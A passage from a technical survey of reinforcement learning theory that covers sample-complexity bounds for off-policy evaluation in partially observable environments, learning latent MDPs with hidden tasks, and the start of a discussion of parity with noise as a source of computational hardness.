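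| History-dependent | History-dependent | Fitted model | Yes | Left open |

They conjecture that the case they leave open, in which the logging policy has memory and only longer futures reveal the state, is intractable.

### A chain that defeats model-free methods

Here, a "model-free" algorithm may use the target policy's action probabilities at each step of each logged episode, given the history so far, but not after histories that aren't in the log. Importance sampling satisfies this definition, as do the method of Uehara and colleagues and most standard model-free methods for MDPs.

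The impossibility proof uses an environment with one state at each step until the last, which has two, left and right. The action at step H − 1 determines which one the agent reaches, and only the left state gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the state throughout. The logging policy chooses left or right at random.

Now consider two target policies:

1. The first goes left at every step if it has always gone left before.
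2. The second does the same until step H − 1, where it goes right.

After any history that contains a move to the right, the two policies act identically. The first has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. To distinguish them, a model-free algorithm needs a logged episode that begins with H − 2 moves to the left. With H = 22, about one episode in a million does, so a log of 100,000 episodes has a 91% chance of containing none. The algorithm then receives the same information in both cases, and its estimate must be wrong by at least ½ for one of the policies.

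The constants in the polynomial guarantee are all small in this environment, with C_O, C_F and C_B equal to 1 and C_A equal to 2. The list of candidate models can contain only the true model, so the evaluator may know everything about the environment but lacks information about the target policy. In the combination lock, the agent instead lacks information about the environment.

The missing information is usually easy to get. If the target policy is a computer program, the evaluator can run it on invented histories as well as logged ones. One simulated episode in the known model is enough to show that the first policy earns 1 and the second earns 0. The theorem therefore limits a class of methods, not off-policy evaluation in general.

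### Fitting a model and simulating the target

The method that succeeds has three steps:

1. Discard every candidate model that violates the revealing condition.
2. Among the rest, choose the model that gives the logged episodes the highest likelihood.
3. Calculate or simulate the target policy's value in that model.

Under single-step revealing, Zhang and Jiang bound the error of this estimate by a constant times

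H² C_O² C_A C_B √(log(N/δ)/n),

whether or not the policies have memory. When the state is visible, the product C_A C_B can be replaced by the familiar ratio of state–action visits.

The proof uses observable operators, which describe how each action and observation change the predictions for what comes next. The maximum-likelihood model predicts logged episodes accurately, so its operators must be nearly correct on the logged beliefs. Because operators act linearly on beliefs, if the logged beliefs vary in every direction, the estimated operators must be nearly correct on all beliefs, including those that the target policy reaches. The proof then replaces the true operators with the estimated ones one step at a time and adds up the errors. It never needs the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of a whole history.

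The guarantee may overstate how many episodes are needed with weak sensors. The number grows as C_O⁴, which is 10⁸ for the sensor with 55% accuracy. But the proof uses C_O only as an upper bound on how much a weighted inverse of the emission matrix can magnify errors. For this sensor, the bound is 100 but the true factor is 10, and its fourth power is 10,000.

Under multi-step revealing, the same bound holds with C_F in place of C_O, as long as the logging policy is memoryless. Data from a memoryless policy can therefore be enough to evaluate a policy that uses its whole history, because the data only have to identify how the environment works. The evaluator already knows how the target policy uses its memory.

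Zhang and Jiang show that a good likelihood isn't enough without the first step of the method. In the chain example, suppose everything before the last step is hidden, and both candidate models have a separate hidden state for every sequence of past actions. One model predicts the same observations as the true environment. The other differs only after an unbroken series of moves to the right, for which it wrongly predicts a reward. Random logging almost never produces that series, so both models usually have the same likelihood, yet they make completely different predictions for a target policy that always goes right.

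If the evaluator filters the models, it has to discard both, because their many hidden states all produce the same observation. The true environment satisfies the revealing condition, but neither model does. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the fitted model is revealing. Zhang and Jiang prove that, for a memoryless logging policy and multi-step revealing candidates, the guarantee holds even if the candidates have the wrong number of hidden states. One candidate needs only to predict the observable data well, and any remaining mismatch adds to the error.

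### Treating similar beliefs alike

Another way to deal with the exponential ratios is to restrict the target policies. Many different histories lead to nearly the same belief, and a sensible policy should act similarly after each of them. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) uses this idea to derive better guarantees for existing model-free algorithms.

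One method divides the possible beliefs into small cells, so that every belief is within ε of its cell's representative in total absolute difference. The logging policy then has to cover cells and actions instead of individual histories. In the tiger problem, 20 readings can form about a million sequences, but the belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, so fifty cells are enough for ε = 0.02.

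This works only if rounding the beliefs does little harm. Zhu and Lu assume that the target policy and its value change smoothly with the belief:

‖π(b) − π(b′)‖₁ ≤ L_π ‖b − b′‖₁ and |V(b) − V(b′)| ≤ L_V ‖b − b′‖₁.

The second condition applies to the version of the policy that acts on rounded beliefs. The optimal value function is always smooth in this sense, with a constant that depends only on the largest reward and the effective horizon. For other policies, the constants can be exponentially large, or no finite constants may exist.

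The chain has only one state, so all histories at step H − 1 give the same belief. The two target policies differ only after an unbroken series of left moves. At least one of them must therefore act differently after histories that give the same belief, which the assumption's first condition forbids.

Zhu and Lu apply their analysis to an algorithm that needs two independent continuations from the same history, so that random noise cancels when it estimates squared residuals. An ordinary log contains only one. Under further assumptions, including that beliefs lie in a low-dimensional space and that the logging policy covers the cells unusually well, the error shrinks as n^(−1/8) and does not grow exponentially with the horizon. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for an average of independent returns.

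Their result for future-dependent value functions addresses the curse of memory more directly. If the policies' choices depend only weakly on anything more than T steps ago, the coverage condition involves the last T steps instead of the whole history. The candidate functions must also be nearly insensitive to distant steps, but the environment can still depend on its distant past. When T grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy and coverage is again better than the worst case, Zhu and Lu obtain an error that shrinks as n^(−1/4).

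Cells don't help if every history reveals a different hidden state, because any two beliefs are then at the maximum distance of 2 and each history needs its own cell. The cells in the guarantee also shrink as n grows, so for a fixed horizon they eventually separate all the histories and the benefit disappears. The analysis is therefore most useful when the horizon is long relative to the amount of data.

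## Logged data from a policy with memory

Zhang and Jiang conjectured that off-policy evaluation is intractable when the logging policy has memory and only longer futures reveal the state, even if the evaluator fits a model. In the autumn of 2026, *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo) and *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues) independently proved the conjecture.

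A logging policy with memory causes no problem when a single observation reveals the state, because that observation depends only on the state. If revealing the state requires a longer future, that future also includes the policy's later actions, which depend on its memory.

### Two lanes that look the same

Jajoo uses a grid with two lanes, 0 and 1. The agent starts in a single state outside the lanes, and every action moves it one column forward. There are three actions:

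- Continue keeps the agent in its lane.
- The upper gate puts it in lane 0, whichever lane it was in.
- The lower gate puts it in lane 1, whichever lane it was in.

The agent cannot see its lane. Before the last step, the observations show only the step number. The last observation is 1 with probability ¼ in lane 0 and ¾ in lane 1, and the reward equals that observation.

The evaluator has two candidate models that differ in one transition. If the first action is to continue, the agent enters lane 0 in Model 0 and lane 1 in Model 1. The target policy always continues, so the agent stays in that lane, and the policy's value is ¼ in Model 0 and ¾ in Model 1. Any estimate with an error below ⅛ therefore identifies the model.

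The logging policy chooses its first action uniformly at random. After that, its choice depends on one of three memory labels:

| What the logger remembers | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has never used a gate | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Its last gate was the upper one | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Its last gate was the lower one | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The logger works out the label from its own past actions and never sees the lane.

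### How rarely an episode helps

Once the agent has passed through a gate, its lane is the same in both models, and so is the distribution of everything that follows. Nothing before the gate helps either, since the observations are blank and the logger's choices don't depend on the lane. An episode is informative only if the logger continues at all H − 1 steps before the last observation. It does so with probability 1/3 at the first step and 2/3 at each of the other H − 2, so

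p_H = (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2).

At H = 24 this is about one episode in 22,000. The target policy takes that path every time.

In an informative episode, the final reward is 1 with probability ¼ in one model and ¾ in the other, which gives a KL divergence of ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. The average logged episode therefore contributes 0.55 p_H, and n episodes contribute n times as much. To pick the right model with probability 1 − δ whichever one is true, the evaluator needs a total of at least (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ). Rearranging gives

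n ≥ 2(1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (p_H ln 3).

For 90% confidence, the right-hand side is 3.2/p_H, or about 72,000 episodes at H = 24. The bound applies to every estimator, regardless of computation time, even if the evaluator can simulate the target policy in both models without limit. Simulation solved the chain example, but here it only returns the values ¼ and ¾, which the evaluator already has.

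The best estimator discards every episode with a gate and checks whether most of the remaining ones ended with a reward, tossing a coin to break ties. Jajoo proves that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case probability of error, and that the number of episodes this one needs grows as (3/2)^H log(1/δ), the same rate as the lower bound. The proof checker Lean has verified these proofs.

An exact formula for the error gives the smallest log with a 90% chance of success:

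| Horizon H | Logged episodes per informative one | Episodes for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 22,445 | 143,982 |

The logs in each row contain about 6.4 informative episodes on average. Jajoo simulated 512 logs of each size, and the estimator failed on 8.6% to 10.2% of them.

Noise in the final reward is only part of the reason the evaluator needs so many episodes. If the last observation showed the lane exactly, one informative episode would be enough, but at H = 24 the evaluator would still need about 36,000 episodes for a 90% chance of success.

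### The same grid with fresh episodes

If the evaluator can run the target policy, seven episodes are enough for 90% success at any horizon, because every episode is informative and the majority of seven final rewards indicates the wrong model only 7% of the time. Jajoo also kept the logger but showed the evaluator the lane at step 2. Four episodes are then enough, because the logger continues at the first step a third of the time, and when it does, the lane identifies the model.

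Unlike in the combination lock, the evaluator knows in advance which actions are informative, because they are the target policy's own. Collecting the needed data through interaction would be easy, so the difficulty comes only from the log. By the calculation above, if 1% of the logged episodes followed the target policy from start to finish, a log of about 640 episodes would be enough, whatever the horizon. A hospital might still find it too risky to follow the target policy in even 1% of episodes.

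The grid is a worst case, and Jajoo does not present it as typical of navigation tasks. The grid rules out a guarantee based only on the coverage and revealing constants, because all of them stay small there.

### Knowing the state without knowing the model

Every action has a probability of at least 1/6, so C_A = 6. The belief-coverage constant C_B is at most 3 because, within either model, the past actions determine the lane, and each lane has a probability of at least 1/3 from the second step on.

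The outcome-revealing constant C_F is at most 35/9, or about 3.9, which is surprisingly small for a grid with blank observations. It is small because the next recorded action is good evidence about the current lane. In Model 0, the agent can be in lane 1 only if its last gate was the lower one, and the logger then takes the lower gate again with probability 2/3. If the agent is in lane 0, the logger takes the lower gate with probability 1/6. In Model 1, the upper gate takes the place of the lower one.

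Someone who knew the model could work out the lane from the past and guess it well from the future. But the evaluator wants to know which model is true. The revealing condition is about how the futures of two states differ within one model, while evaluation depends on how the whole log differs between two models. A gate removes the difference between the logs without changing the difference between the futures.

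Zhang and Jiang's guarantee for memoryless loggers requires the belief to determine the distribution of the logged future. When the logger has memory, this condition fails as early as step 2. In Model 0, continuing first and taking the upper gate first both lead to lane 0, so the beliefs are identical. But the logger then continues with probability 2/3 if it continued first and 1/6 if it took the upper gate first. The table of future probabilities for each state averages over such histories, so it is wrong for each of them.

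Counting the logger's memory as part of the state makes the logger memoryless again. But the enlarged state "in the first lane, no gate so far" is rare, so the coverage constant at step h becomes at least 3(3/2)^(h−2), which is about 4,400 at step 20. Luo and colleagues describe a variant of their own construction in which the coverage constant stays at most 400 after this change, but the revealing constant grows instead, reaching 4^(H−h) at step h.

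The logger has only three memory labels, but they can preserve information from many steps ago. If one agent takes the upper gate and another takes the lower gate, their recent records are the same 50 steps later, although they are in different lanes and the logger will treat them differently. Zhu and Lu's result for policies that depend only weakly on the distant past therefore doesn't apply to the grid.

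### Overwriting a hidden bit

The grid's futures reveal the lane mainly through the logger's recorded actions, so one could object that the grid satisfies the revealing condition on a technicality. Luo and colleagues answer this with a construction in which the observations alone are enough to satisfy the condition.

The hidden state contains a bit. Two actions preserve the bit and two reset it. If the first action is a preserving one, it creates the bit, which is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.4 in the first model and 0.6 or 0.9 in the second, depending on the action. Later preserving actions keep the bit and reveal nothing. A reset replaces it with a new bit, which is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the reset, and the next observation is a noisy reading of the new bit. The last observation shows the current bit exactly and equals the reward. The target policy picks a preserving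 action at random at each step, so its value is ¼ in the first model and ¾ in the second.

The logger stores the label of its first action or its latest reset, whichever is more recent. This label is correlated with the bit and affects which of the two resets the logger chooses. The observation after a reset therefore still depends on the old bit, even though the reset has erased it. The dependence is weak, but it doesn't fade as the horizon grows. The total variation distance between the next observations for the two values of the bit is at least 0.064. C_A is 8, C_B is below 113, and C_F is below 245 even when computed from observations only.

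The logger preserves the bit with probability ¼ at each step, so the original bit survives to the end in one episode out of 4^(H−1). With fewer than about 4^(H−1)/5.2 episodes, any estimator has an error above ⅛ with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two models. At H = 12, this threshold is about 800,000 episodes. The threshold grows faster with H than in the grid because this logger keeps the evidence with probability ¼ per step instead of 2/3.

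For a continuous family of models of this kind, Luo and colleagues show that reducing the error to ε requires on the order of 4^(H−1)/ε² episodes. Importance sampling achieves this rate. Its exponential weights are unavoidable here, although belief coverage makes them unnecessary when the logging policy has no memory.

Evaluation remains hard even when the evaluator doesn't have to learn how to interpret the observations. In a version with eight actions, the evaluator receives the table of future observation probabilities for each state in advance, and this table is the same in both models. It still needs on the order of 4^(H−1) episodes.

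### A condition that is enough

Luo and colleagues also give a condition under which a logger with memory causes no exponential cost. It concerns functions of the logged data, much like the future-dependent value functions of Uehara and colleagues. For a memoryless target policy, let V_N(s) be its value from state s onwards in candidate model N. At every step after the first, there must be a function g of the past and the future such that

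E_M[g | state s, past p] = V_N(s)

for every state s, every past p that can lead to it, and every candidate M that might have generated the data. A future-dependent value function only has to be right on average over the pasts that lead to a state. If the logger is memoryless this makes no difference, because the past then tells nothing about the future beyond the state.

Let C_V be the largest mean square of these functions under any candidate. If the list contains N models including the true one, and belief coverage also holds at the last step, then

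40 H² C_B² C_A² (1 + C_V) log(N/δ)/ε² episodes

are enough. The evaluator again relies on the maximum-likelihood model and doesn't have to find the functions, whose existence is what matters. If two models produce nearly the same logs, the average of any function with a small mean square is nearly the same in both, so the two values of the target policy must be close as well.

The two-lane grid fails this test. After a first move to continue, g would have to average ¼ in Model 0 and ¾ in Model 1. The two futures differ only if the logger continues all the way to the end, so g would have to take enormous values in those few episodes. For their eight-action version, Luo and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible C_V is about 61,000 at H = 12 and roughly quadruples with each further step. Functions that are right only on average have a mean square below 2,660 at every horizon.

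In their example of a problem that passes, the agent sees a hidden bit at odd steps but not at even ones. One action, the probe, leaves the bit unchanged, and the other resets it. The logger may use its whole history in any way, as long as it gives each action a probability of at least ¼. At an even step, the evaluator can take the episodes in which the logger probed, read the bit from the next observation, and divide by the probability of probing. This gives C_V ≤ 4(H − 1)², so on the order of H⁴ log(N/δ)/ε² episodes are enough. Zhang and Jiang's guarantee for single-step revealing doesn't cover this problem, because no single observation at an even step reveals anything.

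### Recording the evidence before it disappears

Adding a sensor can remove the exponential growth in the number of episodes needed, without any change to the logger's behaviour. Luo and colleagues allow one extra reading of the bit per episode, before any reset. If the sensor's reliability is known and it can be used in a fixed share of episodes, the number needed falls to order 1/ε², whatever the horizon. The best time to read the bit is straight after the first action, since waiting only risks losing it.

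This stops working if the sensor has an unknown bias. When 60% of the early readings are 1, the evaluator can't tell whether most of the bits are 1 or the sensor leans that way, and the cost returns to order 4^(H−1)/ε². Readings taken after a reset solve the problem, although the original bit is gone by then. The distribution of the new bits is known, so these readings measure the bias. If a fraction u of episodes has an early reading and a fraction v has one after a first-step reset, the number of episodes is of order

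1 / (ε² [4^−(H−1) + uv/(u + v)]).

In simulations with H = 8 and 20,000 episodes, using only early readings gave a typical error of 0.056 in the estimated value, averaged over two settings of the bits and the bias. Always answering ½ gives a smaller error, 0.04. Splitting the same number of readings between the two kinds reduced the error to 0.020.

### What "revealing" has to mean

Both impossibility results use Zhang and Jiang's definition, in which the logger chooses the future actions and the probabilities for each state are averages over all the histories that lead to it. Zhang and Jiang also suggest a variant for loggers with memory that weights each state by how often the logger visits it. This doesn't help, because its constant is at most 9 in the grid and below 800 in the four-action construction.

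The m-step condition of Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead fixes the actions, so the logging policy's choices can't contribute information. Under this condition, the two-lane grid is as uninformative as a combination lock. Continuing reveals nothing until the last step, and a gate erases the lane, so the condition holds only with m close to H. The same is true of the overwritten bit. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) had already included forced actions in its definition of coverage, for environments in which part of the state is hidden and fixed during each episode.

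The probe example satisfies the fixed-action condition with m = 2. More generally, if m is small and every action has probability at least 1/C_A, the logger takes any given sequence of m − 1 actions with probability at least 1/C_A^(m−1), regardless of its memory. Reweighting those episodes would produce functions like the ones Luo and colleagues require, and the amount of data needed would be exponential in m rather than in H. However, their theorem requires a single function that is correct for every candidate model, while the revealing condition guarantees only a separate function for each model. Neither paper shows whether the fixed-action condition is enough without that requirement.

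## A hidden task that stays fixed for the whole episode

In many problems, the hidden part of the state never changes during an episode. For example, a patient may have one of M undiagnosed conditions throughout treatment. The doctor sees the symptoms and how they respond to treatment, but not the condition. A latent MDP models such problems as a set of M MDPs, or tasks, which share their states and actions but may differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. At the start of each episode, the environment draws one task at random, and the agent does not observe which one. The agent then sees the state and the reward at every step.

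An agent that has the model can keep a belief over the tasks. If T_i and R_i are the transition and reward probabilities of task i, then after action a in state s, reward r and next state s′, the belief becomes

b′(i) = b(i) · T_i(s′ | s, a) · R_i(r | s, a) / c,

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a drug brings down the fever of 80% of patients with one condition and 40% of patients with another, and both are equally common. If the drug works once, the probability of the first condition rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and if it works again, to 0.8.

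Exact planning is still PSPACE-hard, but the belief now has only M entries, one per task, however many states there are. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) point out in *RL for Latent MDPs* that an existing method using a grid over the beliefs comes within ε of the best value in time of order (H²/ε)^(O(M)) · HSA, which is polynomial for a fixed number of tasks. Learning is harder to make tractable.

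### Why the revealing conditions do not cover it

A latent MDP is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, i), where s is the current state and i is the task. The observation includes s but not i, so for each s the emission matrix has the same column for every task, and the single-step revealing condition fails with α = 0.

Longer windows help only if, from every state, some short sequence of actions leads to futures that separate all the tasks and all mixtures of them. This condition can fail even when the agent doesn't need to tell the tasks apart. Suppose two conditions differ only in how patients react to a drug that doctors can give on the first day. From the second day on, the two tasks behave identically, so no window starting then can distinguish them. α is therefore zero, and the guarantee for OMLE, the maximum-likelihood method for revealing POMDPs, doesn't apply. In other latent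 MDPs, a separating sequence exists but is at least M steps long, and the agent doesn't know it in advance.

### A lock built from M tasks

Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that learning a latent MDP can take a number of episodes exponential in M. They use a combination lock in which the agent sees its state, including whether it has failed. With three tasks it works like this, where "fails" means that the agent moves to a dead end and stays there without reward:

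| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Right action continues, others fail | Right action continues, others fail | Right action pays 1 |
| Task 2 | Every action continues | Right action fails, others continue | No reward |
| Task 3 | Right action fails, others continue | Right action continues, others fail | No reward |

At the first step, tasks 1 and 3 react in opposite ways, so exactly one of them fails whichever action the agent takes. At the second step, the remaining one and task 2 react in opposite ways, so again exactly one fails. Whatever the agent does, it reaches the dead end by the end of the first step in a third of episodes and by the end of the second in two thirds, so it learns nothing about the combination from failing. Task 1 survives to the third step only if both earlier actions were right, so the agent gets a reward only after the complete combination,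 and even then only in a third of episodes.

The same pattern works for any M and gives A^M sequences to search. By replacing each state with a small tree of states, Kwon and colleagues raise the number of choices at each stage to about SA/M. With a noisy final reward, the lower bound is of order

(SA/M)^M / ε² episodes.

For 100 states and four actions, (SA/M)^M is 40,000 with two tasks, about 10¹⁶ with ten and about 10²⁶ with 20.

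### Why a fixed number of tasks leaves room

Each stage of this lock needs its own task to offset the effect of the right action. Hiding a combination of 20 actions this way takes 20 tasks, so if the number of tasks M is fixed, the bound doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon.

When every task is deterministic, Kwon and colleagues show that the exponent M is also enough. The agent repeats a sequence of actions on the order of M log M times, which is enough to see every outcome that any of the tasks produces. If the same action in the same situation leads to two different outcomes, each outcome rules out at least one task. That can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode. The agent can therefore summarise its history by the current state and at most M − 1 informative outcomes, and treat each summary as a state of one large MDP. The number of episodes is at most of order

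H(SA)^M · poly(M) · log M.

Earlier work left open whether a similar bound holds when the tasks are random. If an episode is long enough to visit every state and action many times, the agent can sort episodes by task and estimate each task separately. With shorter episodes, it may never find out which task it was in. Later work handled tasks with different rewards but similar transitions. In 2024, Kwon and colleagues gave LMDP-OMLE, the first algorithm for the general case that needs a number of episodes polynomial in S, A and H when M is fixed.

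### The argument for an ordinary MDP

The proof relies on off-policy evaluation, though the agent collects its own data. It is easiest to follow when there is one task. Suppose the agent has tried a policy ψ and kept only models that predict its results well. How wrong can such a model be about another policy π? Kwon and colleagues prove that

error(π) ≤ 2C · Σₕ errorₕ(ψ).

The left side is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of whole episodes under π. The right side contains the same kind of distance under ψ, but only for the state, action and outcome at step h. The coverage ratio C is the largest ratio of how often π visits any state–action pair at a given step to how often ψ does.

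As in off-policy evaluation with visible states, the one-step errors add up but the coverage ratios don't multiply. The error for π is at most 0.1 when C = 5 and there are ten steps with an error of 0.001 at each.

Suppose the agent repeatedly looks for a policy on which two surviving models disagree, runs it, and discards the models that fit the data badly. With unlimited data from each policy, every surviving model would match the true model on all policies tried so far. Two survivors could then disagree on a new policy only if C were infinite, meaning that the new policy reaches some state–action pair at a step where no earlier policy reached it. There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, so the search would end after at most HSA rounds.

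With finite data, each new policy must reach some combination at least twice as often as any earlier policy did. A probability that starts at one in a million can double at most 19 times without exceeding 1. The number of rounds is therefore at most HSA times a logarithm. To guarantee a positive starting probability, the proof compares the true MDP with a slightly altered one in which every state is reachable at every step.

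For N candidate models, this gives a bound of order H⁶S²A² log N/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The best methods for ordinary MDPs need far fewer, on the order of H³SA/ε². But the looser argument never requires the agent to recover a belief from its observations, so Kwon and colleagues can extend it to hidden tasks.

The number of possible surprises can be small even when the state space is huge. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) measure it in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. For each step, they add up, over all state–action pairs, the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair. The largest of these sums is the coverability, C. It is at most SA, and in a block MDP it is at most A times the number of hidden states, however many different images the camera produces. They show that regret over K episodes grows as H√(CK), apart from factors for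 the class of candidate value functions. This class must be closed under the backward computation.

The sum equals the best coverage ratio that a single data distribution could achieve against all policies at once. The agent doesn't need to know that distribution, since its existence limits how different new experience can be. Data that cover only the best policy can be enough for learning from a log. Such data always exist, because the best policy would generate them, but Xie and colleagues prove that their existence isn't enough for exploration.

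### What changes when the task is hidden

With hidden tasks, covering every state and action in every task is no longer enough. Kwon and colleagues show this with an example that can be restated in medical terms. There are three equally common conditions, two visits and two treatments, A and B. At the first visit, treatment A causes a distinctive bad reaction only in condition 1, and treatment B causes a distinctive good reaction only in condition 2.

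The data come from doctors who choose the first treatment at random and always switch at the second visit. In every condition, half the patients receive each treatment at each visit, but nobody receives A twice. Whenever A comes second, B came first, and giving B first can only separate condition 2 from the other two. In the records, A then has an average effect of zero across patients with condition 1 or 3. Its effect may be +1 in condition 1 and −1 in condition 3, or the reverse. A doctor who gives A first, sees the bad reaction and considers giving A again cannot learn from the records which is true.

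The agent therefore has to cover combinations of steps within the same task. Covering all combinations would bring back the exponential growth, but Kwon and colleagues show that combinations of at most 2M − 1 steps are enough. Their proof compares two models with M tasks each, so 2M tasks in total. At each step, they correct for how often each task reaches the states involved, then separate out the part of the outcome's probability that all the tasks share, which contains no evidence about the task. The remainder is zero for at least one task, which drops out of the comparison. After at most 2M − 1 such steps, called checkpoints, nothing remains to compare. With two tasks and 20 steps, there are 1,350 ways to choose one, two or three checkpoints.

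The agent covers the combinations by running segmented policies: it follows one policy up to a checkpoint, a second up to the next, and so on. At each checkpoint, it takes either a uniformly random action or the action given by the current policy. The new policy then starts with no memory of what came before. In the medical example, choosing treatments uniformly at random at both visits would give A twice to a quarter of the patients.

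The new lemma has the same form as the old one. The error for any policy π is at most M · C times the sum of the errors for the segmented policies over all choices of checkpoints and forced actions. C is now the largest ratio, in any task, between the probabilities that π and a segmented policy produce a given combination of states, actions and outcomes at the checkpoints. The agent can't measure C because it doesn't see the task, but C is needed only in the proof.

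### LMDP-OMLE step by step

The agent starts with episodes of random actions and a set of candidate models. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Find a disagreement.** Search for a memoryless policy under which two surviving models predict clearly different distributions of episodes. If there is none, stop and return the best policy for any surviving model.
2. **Run it in segments.** Add the policy to a list of test policies. Combine it with earlier ones in every possible order, with every choice of up to 2M − 1 checkpoints and forced actions, and run a fixed number of episodes for each combination.
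3. **Discard models.** Remove the models that fit the data so far badly, using the same likelihood test as OMLE.

The first step considers only memoryless policies, although the best policy for a latent MDP usually needs memory to identify the task. Within a single task, the state is visible, so no policy with memory can reach a given state more often than the best memoryless one. Kwon and colleagues use this to show that if two models agree within η on all memoryless policies, they agree within

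M · (2H²)^(2M−1) · (MSA)^(2M−1) · η

on all policies. The agent must therefore test very accurately, but it needn't search the enormous class of policies with memory.

The doubling argument now applies to pairs of states within a task. Each new test policy must at least double the probability of getting from some state at one step to some state at a later step in at least one task, though the agent never learns which one. The number of rounds is at most of order MS²H, times a logarithm. The exponent depends on M because the agent combines up to 2M − 1 test policies from its list, and the number of combinations grows as the length of the list to that power.

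### How close the bounds are

For N candidate models, the total number of episodes is of order

(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷ · log(MSAH/ε))^(2M−1) · M⁴H² log N/ε²,

up to a further logarithm, assuming H > 2M. Both this bound and the lower bound of (SA/M)^M/ε² have exponents proportional to M, and both grow as 1/ε² apart from logarithms. The constants in the exponents are far apart. With two tasks, the upper bound contains S¹⁸A¹²H²¹ and the lower bound S²A².

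The bound thus describes how the amount of data needed grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of that amount. With two tasks, ten states and two actions, its main factor falls below the exponential guarantee of 2^H only when an episode has more than about 250 steps, even ignoring the logarithms.

In 2024, Kwon and colleagues left open how far the gap between the exponents could be narrowed. They also asked whether an agent could achieve regret of order √K, and whether the lemma could work with data from an ordinary policy that doesn't switch or force actions at checkpoints.

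### Tasks that differ at every step

The number of episodes can also be polynomial in M if the tasks are easy to tell apart. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) call a latent MDP δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two tasks are at least δ apart in total variation distance. One of their examples of a latent MDP is a robot that moves around a city without weather sensors. If the weather affects the pavement everywhere, every movement provides some evidence about it. The lock-like medical cases, where most treatments have the same effect in several conditions, are not strongly separated.

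Under strong separation, an agent that knows the model can name the most likely task after W steps, with a probability of error of at most

M · exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2),

whatever policy it follows. With five tasks and δ = 0.5, it needs 51 steps to bring this bound below 1%. With δ = 0.25, it needs 200.

Chen and colleagues prove that episodes of roughly this length are also necessary for efficient learning. For large M and small δ and ε, an algorithm can have a polynomial guarantee for all δ-strongly separated problems only if the horizon is at least of order

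log(M/ε)/δ².

The proof converts a hard latent MDP into a separated one by splitting each task into many variants and giving each variant an extra reading with its own distribution. Any two variants differ by at least δ, so the new problem satisfies the definition. But the variants are chosen so that, in a short episode, the distribution of reading sequences averaged over a task's variants is almost the same for every task. The readings therefore reveal very little about the original task. When the episode length is of order log M/δ, ignoring smaller factors, some separated problems still require on the order of A^(H−2) episodes.

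Once the horizon exceeds a threshold of order log(MS/(εδ))/δ², a variant of OMLE needs only about

M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes,

up to logarithms, with the total reward scaled to at most 1. Doubling the number of tasks multiplies this by four at a fixed horizon. In each round, the agent chooses the most promising pair of model and policy, but considers only pairs for which the first W steps would identify the task reliably. The remaining H − W steps must also be long enough to tell the tasks apart.

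The need for both parts is clearest when the first N observed states and the actions between them always rule out all tasks but one. Chen and colleagues show that a horizon of H ≥ 2N is then enough for a polynomial guarantee. With a horizon of 2N − n, some problems with n tasks and A actions require on the order of A^(n−1) episodes. For example, with N = 20, 10 tasks and four actions, shortening the episode from 40 steps to 30 can raise the requirement to the order of 4⁹, or about 260,000. An agent that has the model can always identify the task by step 20, but this agent has to learn the model first.

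Earlier guarantees required stronger assumptions. The 2021 paper by Kwon and colleagues assumed a horizon that grows as 1/δ⁴ and either a good initial model or further conditions for finding one. In their simulations with seven tasks, 15 states and 30 steps, a method that weighted each episode by its likely tasks and re-estimated the tables worked well from a good initial model. From a random start, it settled on wrong tables and a worse policy. For a smaller problem with three tasks, they constructed the initial model from a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones. This construction failed when the total absolute difference between the tasks' transition probabilities was less than 0.2.

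Separation also makes planning easier, though not polynomial. Chen and colleagues' planner keeps the whole history for the first W steps, then commits to the most likely task and follows that task's best policy. The running time is

(SA)^(2 log(M/ε)/δ²)

times a polynomial, which is quasi-polynomial for a fixed δ. It is enough for the tasks to be separated under one optimal policy. Approximating the best value in time polynomial in all the quantities, including 1/ε and 1/δ, is impossible unless P = NP. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a smaller order than log(1/ε)/δ² in general. Longer episodes don't help here, because a planner already knows the tasks and still has to decide how to act before it can identify the current one.

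## The computing time of learning

An agent may have enough data to identify a good policy but no practical way to compute it. OMLE learns a revealing POMDP from polynomially many episodes, but it relies on an optimisation over models that nobody can carry out efficiently. A faster algorithm may exist for this problem, but for some others there is evidence that every algorithm that needs few episodes is slow. Most of this evidence comes from a puzzle about adding up bits.

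### Parity with noise

Each example in the puzzle is a string of n random bits with a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. This label is called the parity of the string on the secret set, and the task is to predict it for new strings.

Finding the secret set is easy without noise. Suppose the strings 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. Adding 110 and 111 position by position, without carrying, gives 001, and their labels add up to 1, so position 3 is in the set. Adding 011 and 111 gives 100, also with label 1, so position 1 is in the set too. Position 2 is not, since 110 would otherwise have the label 0. For strings of length n, the same elimination takes little more than n examples and polynomial time.

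Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability 1/3. The sum of two labels is right with probability 5/9, and the sum of t labels with probability

½ + ½ · (1/3)ᵗ.

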